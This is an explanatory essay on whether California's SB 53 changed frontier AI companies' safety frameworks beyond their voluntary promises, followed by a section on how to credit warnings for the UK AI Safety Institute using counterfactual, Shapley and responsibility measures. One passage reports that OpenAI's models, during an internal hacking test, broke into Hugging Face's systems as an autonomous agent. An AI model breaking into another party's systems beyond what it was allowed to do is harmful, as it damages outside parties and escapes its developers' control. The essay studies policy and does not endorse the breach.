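At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made voluntary promises, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris the following February, and to explain any later changes. They also promised to set limits on acceptable risk and, in the extreme, not to develop or release a model whose risks they could not keep within those limits. SB 53 does not include that last duty. Anthropic had already published its Responsible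 Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework that December.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, or in some other way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's underlying duties began on 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026. The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

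| Duty in SB 53 | Seoul commitments | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Yes | Full text to the regulator, public summary if needed |
| Follow the framework | Yes, with no penalty | Yes |
| Explain changes within 30 days | Yes, with no deadline | Yes, in a record of changes |
| Publish risk assessments with each new model | A general promise of openness | Report to the regulator before release |
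| Report serious incidents to the government | No | Yes, within 2 days if they affect critical infrastructure |
| Protect whistleblowers | No | Yes |

Companies already published much of the material for the transparency reports in *system cards*, the documents they release with new models. SB 53 lets a system card serve as the report.

In the law's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but called some developers' reporting inconsistent and insufficient. The law's overlap with the companies' promises is also partly a result of how such laws get passed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026, found that the most demanding bills had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The promises may therefore have helped the California law pass.

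### The major and the sergeant

A company that publishes a framework may be following its own policy, keeping its promise at Seoul, or obeying the EU's rules or California's. This resembles a case the philosopher Jonathan Schaffer called *trumping*, in which a major and a sergeant both order soldiers to advance, and the soldiers obey the major because of his rank. The sergeant's order arrives on time, unlike Billy's stone in the bottle example, and the soldiers do exactly what it commands, but it isn't the reason they advance.

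Someone watching couldn't tell which officer the soldiers were obeying. If either officer had kept quiet, the soldiers would still have advanced, so neither order passes the but-for test. Changing the orders is more revealing, because if the major shouted "Halt!" and the sergeant "Advance!", the soldiers would halt. A structural equation gives the same answer if each officer's variable records what he ordered, and not just whether he spoke. Similarly, to find out which rule a company is obeying, we should look for points on which the rules differ.

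In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that have published one, and traced the changes across twelve revisions. Microsoft promised in its 2025 framework to discuss every six months how to improve it. SB 53 and the EU code both require a review at least once a year. In February 2026 Microsoft changed its interval to at least every twelve months, saying it was aligning its schedule "with regulatory obligations". The legal requirements seem to have led Microsoft to weaken its own promise, although it could have kept to six months and still complied with both.

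Wording and dates can also help. On 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its "Risk Management Framework" with a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework", the term used in California. The June 2026 version refers to "systemic risk", the European term. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025. The current version repeats SB 53's 30-day rule almost word for word, but sorts its thresholds by categories of "systemic risk" and includes a record of changes, which the EU code requires and SB 53 does not. Anthropic appears to have written one document to satisfy both SB 53 and the EU code.

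Neither law explains why companies first published frameworks. Seven of the twelve developers published their first one between 3 and 17 February 2025, around the Paris summit, which the Seoul commitments had set as the deadline. SB 53 did not yet require frameworks. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* dates the addition of that requirement to 9 July 2025. The promise at Seoul therefore probably determined when most of these companies published, while the laws later shaped the documents.

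### A comparison that could show an effect

Comparing companies' conduct before and after January 2026 isn't enough, because the models, the competition and the EU's rules were all changing too. A better method compares duties. Let $N$ be the share of covered companies doing something that was new in SB 53, such as sending the state summaries of internal risks, and let $O$ be the share doing something they had already promised, such as publishing a framework. The estimated effect of the law is

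$$(N_{\text{after}} - N_{\text{before}}) - (O_{\text{after}} - O_{\text{before}}).$$

Economists call this *difference-in-differences*. Suppose that $N$ rises from 10 to 80 per cent while $O$ rises from 90 to 95. The estimated effect of the law is $70 - 5 = 65$ percentage points, where subtracting the 5 is meant to remove whatever made companies more open in general. The method assumes that both shares would have risen equally without the law, which is doubtful here because $O$ starts at 90 per cent and can rise by at most 10 points.

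The same method can be used to compare companies. If the law matters most where no promise backs it up, it should change companies without earlier frameworks more than those with them. Six of the 16 companies that signed at Seoul do not appear in Zhu's collection: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. A first framework from one of them soon after SB 53 took effect would have been good evidence that the law worked. All twelve developers in the collection published their first framework by February 2025, so by Zhu's count the law had not led any new developer to publish one by the summer of 2026. But the law covers only developers of very large models, so it may not have applied to some of the six.

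Researchers also have to choose the date from which to measure the law's effect, because a company may act when a bill looks likely to pass, when the governor signs it or when it takes effect. The EU's duties began after SB 53 was expanded but before it was signed. Meta can help researchers separate the effects of SB 53 from those of the EU rules because it did not sign the EU code, though the AI Act still applies to it.

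The duties most likely to show an effect are the hardest for outsiders to observe. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the incidents every year, starting in January 2027. Until then, outsiders can mostly study the duties that companies had already promised to meet, where the law could add the least.

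### The record in 2026

Zhu's main question was whether a reader could learn what had changed in a framework from the company's own account of the revision. In revisions completed before 2026, the accounts failed to fully identify 60 per cent of the material changes. In those completed afterwards, the figure was 67 per cent. Zhu draws no causal conclusion from so few revisions, three before and five after. The result isn't evidence that companies broke the law either, because SB 53 requires a justification and not a list of changes. A company can comply by explaining in general terms why it revised the document. (Zhu was the only human coder. He relied on Claude models for much of the coding and for checking it, although different models produced similar totals.)

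xAI's case is more troubling. Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June 2026 revision, 24 of which weakened, removed or moved a commitment, and found no public explanation for any of them. xAI had promised at Seoul to explain such changes publicly, and SB 53 now requires a justification within 30 days of a "material modification". The law doesn't define that phrase, so a court might have to decide whether it covers these changes. If it does, xAI failed to give an explanation that both its own promise and the law required.

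Other figures give some support to the view that the law made a difference. By Zhu's counts, new commitments made up 26 per cent of all material changes before 2026 and 43 per cent afterwards. More than half of the increase came from Meta, which added 57 commitments in April 2026, and without Meta the later figure is 32 per cent. Meta never signed the EU code, so its additions are consistent with SB 53 having influenced it, but it was also replacing a framework more than a year old. The law may also have influenced xAI's December 2025 revision, which came out just before the deadline. It was the only one of xAI's four revisions in which new and strengthened commitments clearly outnumbered weakened ones, by eight to one.

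Companies had not promised at Seoul to report incidents, so SB 53's reporting requirement should have made the most difference. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, as Arnold and Llerena recount, OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of hacking ability. At a hearing in August, a state official said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

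The public therefore learned about the attack without the law's help, because two companies chose to disclose it. A broader law might have made more difference. Mission Local reports that OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. If the law had covered it, a report would have been due 15 days later, well before Hugging Face's announcement. Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. He was running for Congress when he said so and had an obvious interest in the answer, but OpenAI also seems to think the existing law is too narrow. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026).

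Enforcement has so far relied on powers that would exist without SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation into OpenAI, and Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) relays a report that he was watching the industry's compliance with state laws on consumer protection, data security, privacy, competition and civil rights. OpenAI had also accepted security commitments in a binding agreement when it restructured in 2025.

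SB 53 does add a duty for companies to follow their own frameworks, but that duty is hard to enforce when a framework is vague. Intelligibberish's *OpenAI May Have Violated California's New AI Safety Law* (2026) covers an early accusation that OpenAI had not followed its framework. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode complained that the company was calling its criteria ambiguous instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had already warned that it was legally unclear what would count as a violation. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

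### When the backup depends on the law

So far, the companies' promises have looked like a backup that would have been there without any law. Let $P = 1$ if companies publish frameworks, $V = 1$ if they have promised to, and $L = 1$ if a law requires it or is in prospect. Then

$$P = V \text{ or } L.$$

If companies would have promised even without the law, $V$ and $P$ both stay at 1 when we set $L$ to 0, so the law is redundant.

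But companies may also make promises to persuade legislators that no law is necessary. In that case the promise depends on the prospect of a law, and the model needs another equation:

$$V = L.$$

If we set $L$ to 0, both $V$ and $P$ become 0. The frameworks therefore depended on the law, even if every company published one before the law existed. Here the backup disappears along with the cause, unlike in the assassins example, where the backup stepped in when the cause was absent ($B = 1 - A$).

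Whether the law made a difference also depends on whether we compare it with a veto or with no legislative effort at all. If Newsom had vetoed SB 53 in September 2025, legislators could have tried again the next year, so companies would still have had a reason to look responsible. His signature may therefore have been redundant, even if the years of debate before it influenced companies. Signing the law could even have weakened some promises, because once a law has passed, companies are no longer trying to head it off and have less reason to do more than it requires.

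The evidence is mixed on whether the promises depended on a threat of regulation. Companies signed at Seoul while California's legislature was considering SB 1047 and the EU was completing its AI Act. OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed SB 1047, so they had a motive to show that voluntary rules were enough. But Anthropic and OpenAI had published their policies in 2023, before SB 1047 existed. The seven frameworks of February 2025 came out after Newsom's veto and before SB 53 required any, so they can't have depended much on California. They may still have depended on Europe, where the AI Act had become law and officials were drafting the code.

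Internal company records from 2024 would be better evidence if they showed staff proposing a framework to stop a bill, or proposing one without mentioning legislation. Without such records, it seems reasonable to think the earliest frameworks would have appeared anyway, and to be much less sure about the companies that waited for the deadline.

### A redundant law as insurance

Supporters can also defend a redundant law as insurance. It changes little while companies keep their promises, but it is meant to bind them if they stop. Its value depends on how often companies break their promises and whether the law would still work when they do.

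Voluntary promises do fail. Four developers agreed in 2023 to let governments test their models before release, but by the following April three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to reporting cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. In Zhu's data, 75 per cent of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved them. He calls attention to several from 2025 and 2026:

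- In April 2025 OpenAI dropped a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to examine its models, leaving only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation.
- In February 2026 Anthropic removed a promise to pause training if its security was inadequate for the model. It now promises to delay only while it has a significant lead over its competitors.
- In April 2026 Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its rule for high-risk models.
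- In June 2026 xAI replaced a numerical limit on how often its models could be dishonest in a test with a general statement about acceptable risk.

The last three changes came after SB 53 took effect, and the law prevented none of them. A company must follow its framework, but it can rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version with a justification. The law therefore protects against a company breaking a promise, but not against it withdrawing one. If a given promise has a 20 per cent chance of lapsing each year, and four in five lapses are rewrites, the law can help in at most 4 per cent of years, and only if someone enforces it.

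There is one partial exception. When Anthropic removed its detailed plans for security audits from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, a more general commitment to independent review remained in the compliance framework it had written for regulators. But we can't be sure the law saved this commitment, because Anthropic might have left the original plans in place if it had not had a second document.

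In explaining its February revision, Anthropic said it was adopting commitments it could realistically keep on its own, while setting out the risks that the whole industry would need to address. This suggests that some of its stronger promises had depended on an expectation that other companies would be bound too. If so, a law with real standards could have preserved those promises by removing the disadvantage of being the only company to keep them.

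The law could still make a difference by making better laws easier to pass. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes its purpose as producing evidence for future policy, and credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to make recommendations on mandatory outside verification, shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The attack on Hugging Face would probably have led to a similar order anyway, but because of SB 53, California already had a reporting office and definitions to amend, which may have saved months. SB 1047 might have saved more time. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that it would have brought state AI policy forward by about two years.

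### The case that it adds cost and little safety

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that preventing catastrophes requires proven capabilities and verified compliance, and that SB 53 secures only "disclosure of intent". Much of the evidence from 2026 supports this. The law did not apply to the year's best-known incident, and companies kept weakening their frameworks. Weakenings made up a similar share of changes to existing commitments before 2026 (78 per cent) and afterwards (72 per cent).

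If companies were already doing nearly everything the law requires, complying should cost them little. The penalty for a violation is at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. The extra cost has to come from making the duties legal ones, which can require lawyers' time and duplicate documents. Anthropic, for example, now maintains a compliance framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in July 2026 it had to revise the framework to match changes in the policy.

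The law could also weaken safety in a less visible way, because a company that can be fined for breaking its own rules has a reason to write rules that are hard to break. Zhu found that companies repeatedly removed numbers from their thresholds. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one danger level as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", over the rate of 2020 to 2024. In September 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53, it dropped both the figure and the dates. Fear of penalties might explain that change and xAI's, but competition probably explains more. Companies were weakening their frameworks just as often before the law, and Anthropic had already softened an earlier promise to pause in October 2024.

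Legislators could reduce this incentive by setting minimum standards, so that a company gained nothing from promising less. They could also require each revision to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, as Zhu proposes. Anthropic already publishes a marked-up copy with most of its revisions, so this would take companies little work. This requirement would also be a stricter test of whether the law changes what companies do than the duty to publish a framework, because most companies don't yet list their changes this way voluntarily.

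## Which warnings led to the UK's AI Safety Institute

Britain had a public body for testing AI models almost two years before California passed SB 53. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced the AI Safety Institute on 26 October 2023, after a year in which ChatGPT had become famous and some of the best-known people in the field had warned that AI could kill everyone. The people who gave those warnings, and the donors who supported them, might reasonably ask how much credit they deserve for the institute. Dates and documents rule out some claims to credit. But if several warnings could each have been enough to bring the institute about, the answer also depends on how we divide credit, and the usual measures give different results.

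### The taskforce that came first

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In December the AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised the British government, sent ministers a memo urging rapid action on large language models (AI Council, *The UK foundation models opportunity*, 2023). On 13 March 2023 the government announced a taskforce on these models in an update to its defence and foreign policy (RUSI, *How Refreshing?*). In the update, the government cited the launch of ChatGPT and Google's Bard and asked the taskforce to build up Britain's own capability (UK government, 2023).

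The open letter calling for a pause appeared nine days later, on 22 March, so it can't have led to the taskforce. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter could have influenced the decision to give the taskforce £100 million, announced on 24 April, and IBTimes UK's *British government announces £100 million investment into new AI Taskforce* mentioned the letter. But the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* was mainly about economic growth and better public services. In it, the government promised the first pilots in public services within six months and presented safety largely as a way to make the public and businesses confident enough to use AI.

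The warnings became more alarming in May. At the start of the month Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. Six days later all three men signed a one-sentence statement, along with hundreds of scientists and executives, that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

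On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety. Later that month the government chose Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, an investor, had warned in the *Financial Times* in April about a race to build "God-like AI". Ministers renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, according to a statement to Parliament. On 2 November, the last day of the summit, the government confirmed that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the taskforce's other work, on national capability and uses of AI in the public sector, stayed in the science department.

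| Decision | Date in 2023 | What had happened since the previous decision |
|---|---|---|
| Create a taskforce | 13 March | ChatGPT's release, the AI Council's memo |
| Give it £100 million | 24 April | The pause letter, Hogarth's article |
| Host a summit | 7 June | Hinton's warning, the meeting with company heads, the extinction statement |
| Create an institute | 26 October | The taskforce's first months of safety research |

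The government's emphasis changed from adoption to safety between late April and June, so the warnings of May are the best candidates for the cause. The extinction statement is a weaker candidate than it looks. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) describes policymakers as panicking after the statement when Sunak announced the summit. But the announcement came only eight days after the statement, which is little time to plan a global summit, and Sunak was already discussing existential threats before the statement came out.

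Sunak quoted the extinction statement in October, when he announced the institute in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). This shows that he knew of the statement and found it useful for justifying the institute, but not that he would have decided differently without it. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, mentioned none of the year's warnings in her foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), and instead called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity".

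People who took part also credit less public work. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised Sunak, helped design the taskforce that spring. He told TIME that governments had ways to communicate with each other but not with OpenAI and Anthropic, and he thought he could bridge the gap. Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, argues that most concrete progress on the worst risks, arguably including the network of safety institutes, came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, many of them influenced by much older writings about AI risk. If so, a book that a future adviser read years earlier may have mattered more than anything published in May 2023.

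Muehlhauser's employer funds such work, so he has a stake in this explanation. But critics of the AI safety movement also think it was influential. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, complains that fears for humanity's survival became the main focus in 2023 and distracted policymakers from harms that companies were already causing.

### Would Britain have built one anyway?

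In 2026 a group of effective altruists argued about whether the AI safety movement had changed anything. One sceptic thought that governments might have become just as interested in AI without it, because films such as *The Terminator* had made dangerous machines a familiar idea decades earlier and the progress of language models would have alarmed officials anyway. The sceptic gave the example of Australia, whose government was considering its own institute but mostly talked about deepfake pornography and lost jobs.

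A defender of the movement replied that it had led to more institutes with better staff, partly because people who cared about the problem had accepted lower pay. The defender also argued that getting something earlier is valuable even if it would have come eventually. Another reader complained that this did not answer the sceptic. A list of what the movement helped to build doesn't show what would have existed without it.

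The British government would almost certainly have had some body working on advanced AI, because it announced the taskforce before the main warnings of 2023. That body might well have tested models too. In April 2023 the AI Council proposed a "proving ground" for examining models' abilities and failures before deployment. But the harms the council described were mostly bias, false information, loss of privacy, monopoly and unemployment. The institute's founding document also made loss of control one of four priorities for testing, and gave the examples of models that deceive their operators or copy themselves. Of all the institute's work, this priority depended most on people who had spent years worrying about loss of control. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI policy, dates concern about catastrophic risks to around 2012, but finds that discussion of regulation at the time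 focused on bias and discrimination.

The institute has since moved further from what the AI Council proposed. Fortune (2025) reported that the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would no longer focus on bias.

Other countries' institutes are weak evidence that Britain would have built one anyway. About a year after the summit, the British institute (AISI) counted ten equivalent bodies in an international network. But Britain's came first and the others may have copied it, so we can't assume that ten governments reached the idea independently. If some did copy it, the warnings that influenced Britain also had effects in other countries.

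### Why the impacts don't add up

If Hinton's warning and the extinction statement would each have been enough to turn the taskforce towards safety, each has a counterfactual impact of 0, even though removing both would have prevented the change. If the government needed both, each has an impact of 1. It might have needed both because it would have dismissed one worried scientist as eccentric and a statement with no famous defector behind it as a stunt. The impacts add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, although both cases lead to the same single institute.

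In *Triple counting impact in EA* (2018), the charity founder Joey Savoie complained that effective altruist organisations were making this mistake with donations. He compared them to teams at the World Health Organization in the 1990s, whose separate estimates of deaths from four diseases in one poor country added up to more than the total number of deaths there. In one of his examples, a donor hears about effective giving from one group, signs pledges with two others, and gives $1,000 through a fourth. If each group spent $500 on reaching the donor, each can report that it raised two dollars for every dollar spent, even though together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

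John Halstead, a researcher at a charity that advises donors, replied that individual impacts need not add up to the combined impact. He imagined that Giving What We Can had only one member, Darren, who gave $1 million to good charities only because the group persuaded him. The donation would not have happened without Darren or without the group, so each has an impact of $1 million. Yet removing both would still lose only $1 million. Halstead saw no paradox, because removing only Darren, removing only the group and removing both are three separate hypothetical scenarios.

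Halstead is right about the logic, but an organisation can calculate correctly and still help to waste money. In an example from a comment under Savoie's post, GiveWell spends $6 on research, another group spends $6 on publicising it, and donors give $10 as a result. If GiveWell will do its research regardless, spending $6 on publicity to raise $10 is a good deal, but someone funding both would spend $12 to raise the same $10. Halstead later accepted that Savoie's main concern was coordination, and agreed with him about that.

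In practice the totals may not be far wrong. Another commenter, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, said the charity rarely claimed more than 30 per cent of the impact of a career change. It usually assumed that the person would have made the same change anyway, between six months and four years later. The argument over who else would have developed RLHF rests on the same reasoning. Halstead's charity once asked campaigners what share of the credit they deserved for a new policy, and got answers such as "40%" that it could not interpret. It learned more by asking when the policy would have come about without them.

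### A rule for dividing the credit

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, divides a joint result so that the shares add up to the whole. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and record how much each adds on arrival. Then average over every possible order. For contributor $i$ in a group $N$ of $n$ contributors, the Shapley value is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big),$$

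where $v(S)$ is what the set of contributors $S$ would have achieved without the others. The difference on the right is what $i$ adds to $S$, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$.

Two warnings each get half the credit, whether either would have been enough alone or both were needed. The first to arrive adds the whole effect if either was enough, and the second adds it if both were needed. Each warning is in that position in one of the two possible orders, so the credit is split equally.

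A better model of events in Britain includes the taskforce, because a warning was unlikely to produce an institute within months unless the government already had a team with money and access to the prime minister. Let $C$ be the taskforce, $A$ Hinton's warning and $B$ the extinction statement, and suppose that the institute appears if $C$ is present together with $A$ or $B$. There are six possible orders:

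| Order of arrival | Whose arrival completes the set |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

The taskforce completes the set in four of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. Each warning completes it in one order, so each has a value of 1/6. By contrast, the taskforce's counterfactual impact is 1 and each warning's is 0. This history is simplified, since nobody knows whether either warning alone would have been enough. The orders are also hypothetical, and in reality the taskforce came first, then Hinton's warning, then the statement. Speaking before the statement came out doesn't raise Hinton's Shapley value.

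Sempere's *Shapley values* argues that effective altruists should use this measure of credit instead of counterfactual impact. When either of two applicants could fill a job, the employer gets 2/3 of the credit and each applicant gets 1/6. Under the but-for test, neither applicant makes any difference, because the other could have filled the job. Sempere would also give Newton and Leibniz half the credit each for inventing calculus, instead of none. If ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, he would hold each responsible for a tenth of the damage, whereas under the but-for test none of them would be responsible.

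Sempere argues for the Shapley value partly on mathematical grounds. It is the only rule with all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total, contributors who play the same part get equal shares, someone who never adds anything gets nothing, and shares in separate projects can be added together.

Counting only counterfactual impact can also give donors bad incentives. Suppose Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Project P produces 15 units of benefit if both give to it and nothing otherwise. If they each fund a separate smaller project, each project produces 10 units. A donor who counts only counterfactual impact credits their own gift to P with all 15 units, because P would produce nothing without it. Both therefore give to P, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value of each gift to P is only 7.5 units, so donors who follow it choose the smaller projects.

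### Paying for a warning that changes nothing

Sempere also claims that if everyone maximises their own Shapley value per dollar, the total benefit will be as large as possible. This fails when a contribution is redundant. A commenter on Savoie's post imagines 100 organisations campaigning for a policy when any 50 would have been enough. Each organisation's Shapley value is a hundredth of the benefit, even though funding any one of them made no difference.

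Following Shapley values can also lead a donor to the wrong choice in the British example. Suppose a donor values the institute at $60 million, the taskforce already exists, and Hinton has already given a warning that is certain to be enough to secure the institute. The donor has $1 million to spend on either organising the extinction statement or a training course worth $5 million. The statement's Shapley value is a sixth of $60 million, or $10 million, so a donor who follows Shapley values pays for the statement. The course then goes unfunded, although the institute would have been created without the statement.

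The statement's $10 million comes out of Hinton's share. Before the statement, Hinton and the taskforce each have $30 million of the credit. Afterwards, Hinton has $10 million, the statement $10 million and the taskforce $40 million. The total is still $60 million, which would have shown the donor that the statement added nothing. But the change in the total is the statement's counterfactual impact, so a donor who looks at it doesn't need the Shapley value.

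### Responsibility on an 11–0 vote

Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed another measure in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They ask how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular contributor. If the smallest number is $k$, the contributor's *degree of responsibility* is

$$\frac{1}{k + 1}.$$

Suppose a committee of 11 votes unanimously for a bill. No single vote made a difference. But if five members had voted against, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have reversed it. So $k = 5$, and each member has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. The Shapley value gives each member 1/11, because all 11 are interchangeable and the shares must add up to 1, whereas the degrees of responsibility add up to 11/6. On a 6–5 vote, each member of the majority has a degree of responsibility of 1, for a total of 6.

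The three measures give these results for the British example:

| | Taskforce | Hinton's warning | Extinction statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual impact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |

Each warning has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 because only one change, the absence of the other warning, would have made it decisive. The measure therefore helps to judge how much redundancy there was. A campaign group with a degree of responsibility of 1/50 could probably stop work safely, while one at 1/2 would become essential if a resignation or lost grant stopped the work of just one other group.

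However, the measure counts the changes without accounting for how likely they are. Hinton might easily have stayed at Google, but it is hard to imagine five members of a unanimous committee all changing their minds. Chockler and Halpern partly allow for uncertainty with a separate measure, the *degree of blame*, the responsibility a person should expect to have given what they know when they act. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

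### Choosing the next grant and crediting the last one

Like the marksmen, a donor has to act before knowing which contribution will matter. Suppose that the taskforce is in place and that each warning has a 30 per cent chance of persuading the government, independently of the other. The first raises the chance of an institute from zero to 30 per cent. The second helps only if the first fails, so it adds

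$$0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21.$$

If the institute is worth $60 million, the second warning is worth $12.6 million in expectation, so a donor should be willing to pay $1 million for it. If both warnings turn out to have been persuasive, each will have had a counterfactual impact of 0, but paying for the second was still a good decision. The donor in the earlier example made a mistake because Hinton's warning was already certain to be enough.

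Expected counterfactual impact is therefore the right measure for choosing a grant, but donors have to account for each other's decisions. If two foundations each assume that the other will pay for the only warning, each concludes that its own money would add nothing, and neither pays. Alice and Bob have the opposite problem, because each gives to P on the assumption that the other will too. All four donors could avoid these mistakes by talking to each other and comparing whole sets of grants. Alice and Bob would then see, without needing the Shapley value, that moving both gifts gains five units.

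Crediting past work is a different task. If a foundation awarded a prize for the institute based on counterfactual impact, the people behind the two warnings would get nothing if either warning alone was enough, and would each get the full prize if both were needed. Shares based on the Shapley value always add up to the full prize, and they reward people for their work even when someone else's would have been enough.

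But the shares depend on whom the foundation counts as a separate contributor. If it counts the British government as two essential contributors, Sunak and the taskforce's officials, each warning's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12, although the warnings haven't changed. Sempere finds the same effect in an invented example in which an Indian state government vaccinates children and a charity sends reminders to parents. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations, at 40 cents each, if the government counts as one contributor, but for only about 45,000, at $2.20 each, if it counts as ten essential agencies. Anyone awarding a prize would have to settle the list of contributors first.

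Credit for past work also affects what people do next. If every group that joins a crowded campaign can expect a share of the credit, more groups will join campaigns that are already succeeding. A foundation can limit this by giving credit only for work that seemed likely to matter when it began. That would exclude the hundredth group to join a campaign that needed only 50, but would still reward someone who organised a second warning without knowing whether the first would work.

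### When the benefit comes all at once

A donor who wants to choose by counterfactual impact still has to estimate it, often from what past donations achieved. In *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, Côté and Steuwer (2022) argue that charity evaluators do this by assuming smooth returns. If the last $1,000 bought a certain number of mosquito nets, the next $1,000 should buy about the same number. Côté and Steuwer call this method "myopic marginalism" and think it fails when nothing happens until support reaches a threshold.

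In one illustration, a farmer needs to move heavy rocks from her field, and each rock takes two people to lift. If she hires one worker, sees no result and concludes that the next worker will also achieve nothing, the rocks will stay where they are. The main historical example is footbinding in China, which lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation once a large enough minority of families gave it up. The first families to stop made their daughters harder to marry and changed little else, so an evaluator measuring results at that point would have rated the campaign a failure.

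Political warnings could work the same way. If ministers will act only when they hear the same concern from, say, 50 credible people, only the fiftieth will seem to have made a difference. Someone assessing Britain in April 2023 could have concluded that a decade of concern about catastrophic AI had led to almost no government action, and advised donors to stop funding such work just before the government acted.

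A donor who doesn't know how many supporters are needed can still estimate the value of adding one. If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 100, each new supporter has a 1 per cent chance of being the decisive one, which for a $60 million institute is worth $600,000. Expected returns then rise steadily with each supporter, even though the actual returns come all at once. This works less well for a donor who has some idea of the threshold. If there are ten supporters and the threshold is known to be 50, paying for one more achieves nothing unless the other 39 are also funded, so the donor should pay for all 40 or none, unless others will fund the rest.

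Côté and Steuwer accept that the Shapley value handles thresholds correctly in principle, but doubt that anyone has the data to calculate it. The calculation requires knowing what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved, and campaigners usually don't know where the threshold was. The British example has three contributors and therefore eight combinations, while ten contributors would have 1,024. We have seen the result of only one of the eight. We can guess, for example, that two warnings without a taskforce would not have produced an institute by November, but nobody knows what Sunak would have done after Hinton's warning alone.

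They conclude that donors should accept a less precise ranking of charities, and that it can be reasonable to support campaigns whose effects nobody can measure well. If an evaluator finds no effect, that means little when the method would have missed it anyway. This is a fair defence of campaigns against a demand for proof that they could never meet. But it applies equally to campaigns that will never reach their threshold, so it doesn't help a donor decide which campaigns to support.

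### How AI safety funders judge their own effect

In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimates that 30 to 60 people direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year to AI safety work, and expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. He thinks that funders such as Coefficient Giving, the largest in the field, have a strong record of "counterfactually seeding" organisations and careers. Grantmakers also recruit founders for projects that nobody has proposed. The funder then has a good claim to have made a difference, because it knows what the founder was doing before and can ask what they would have done next.

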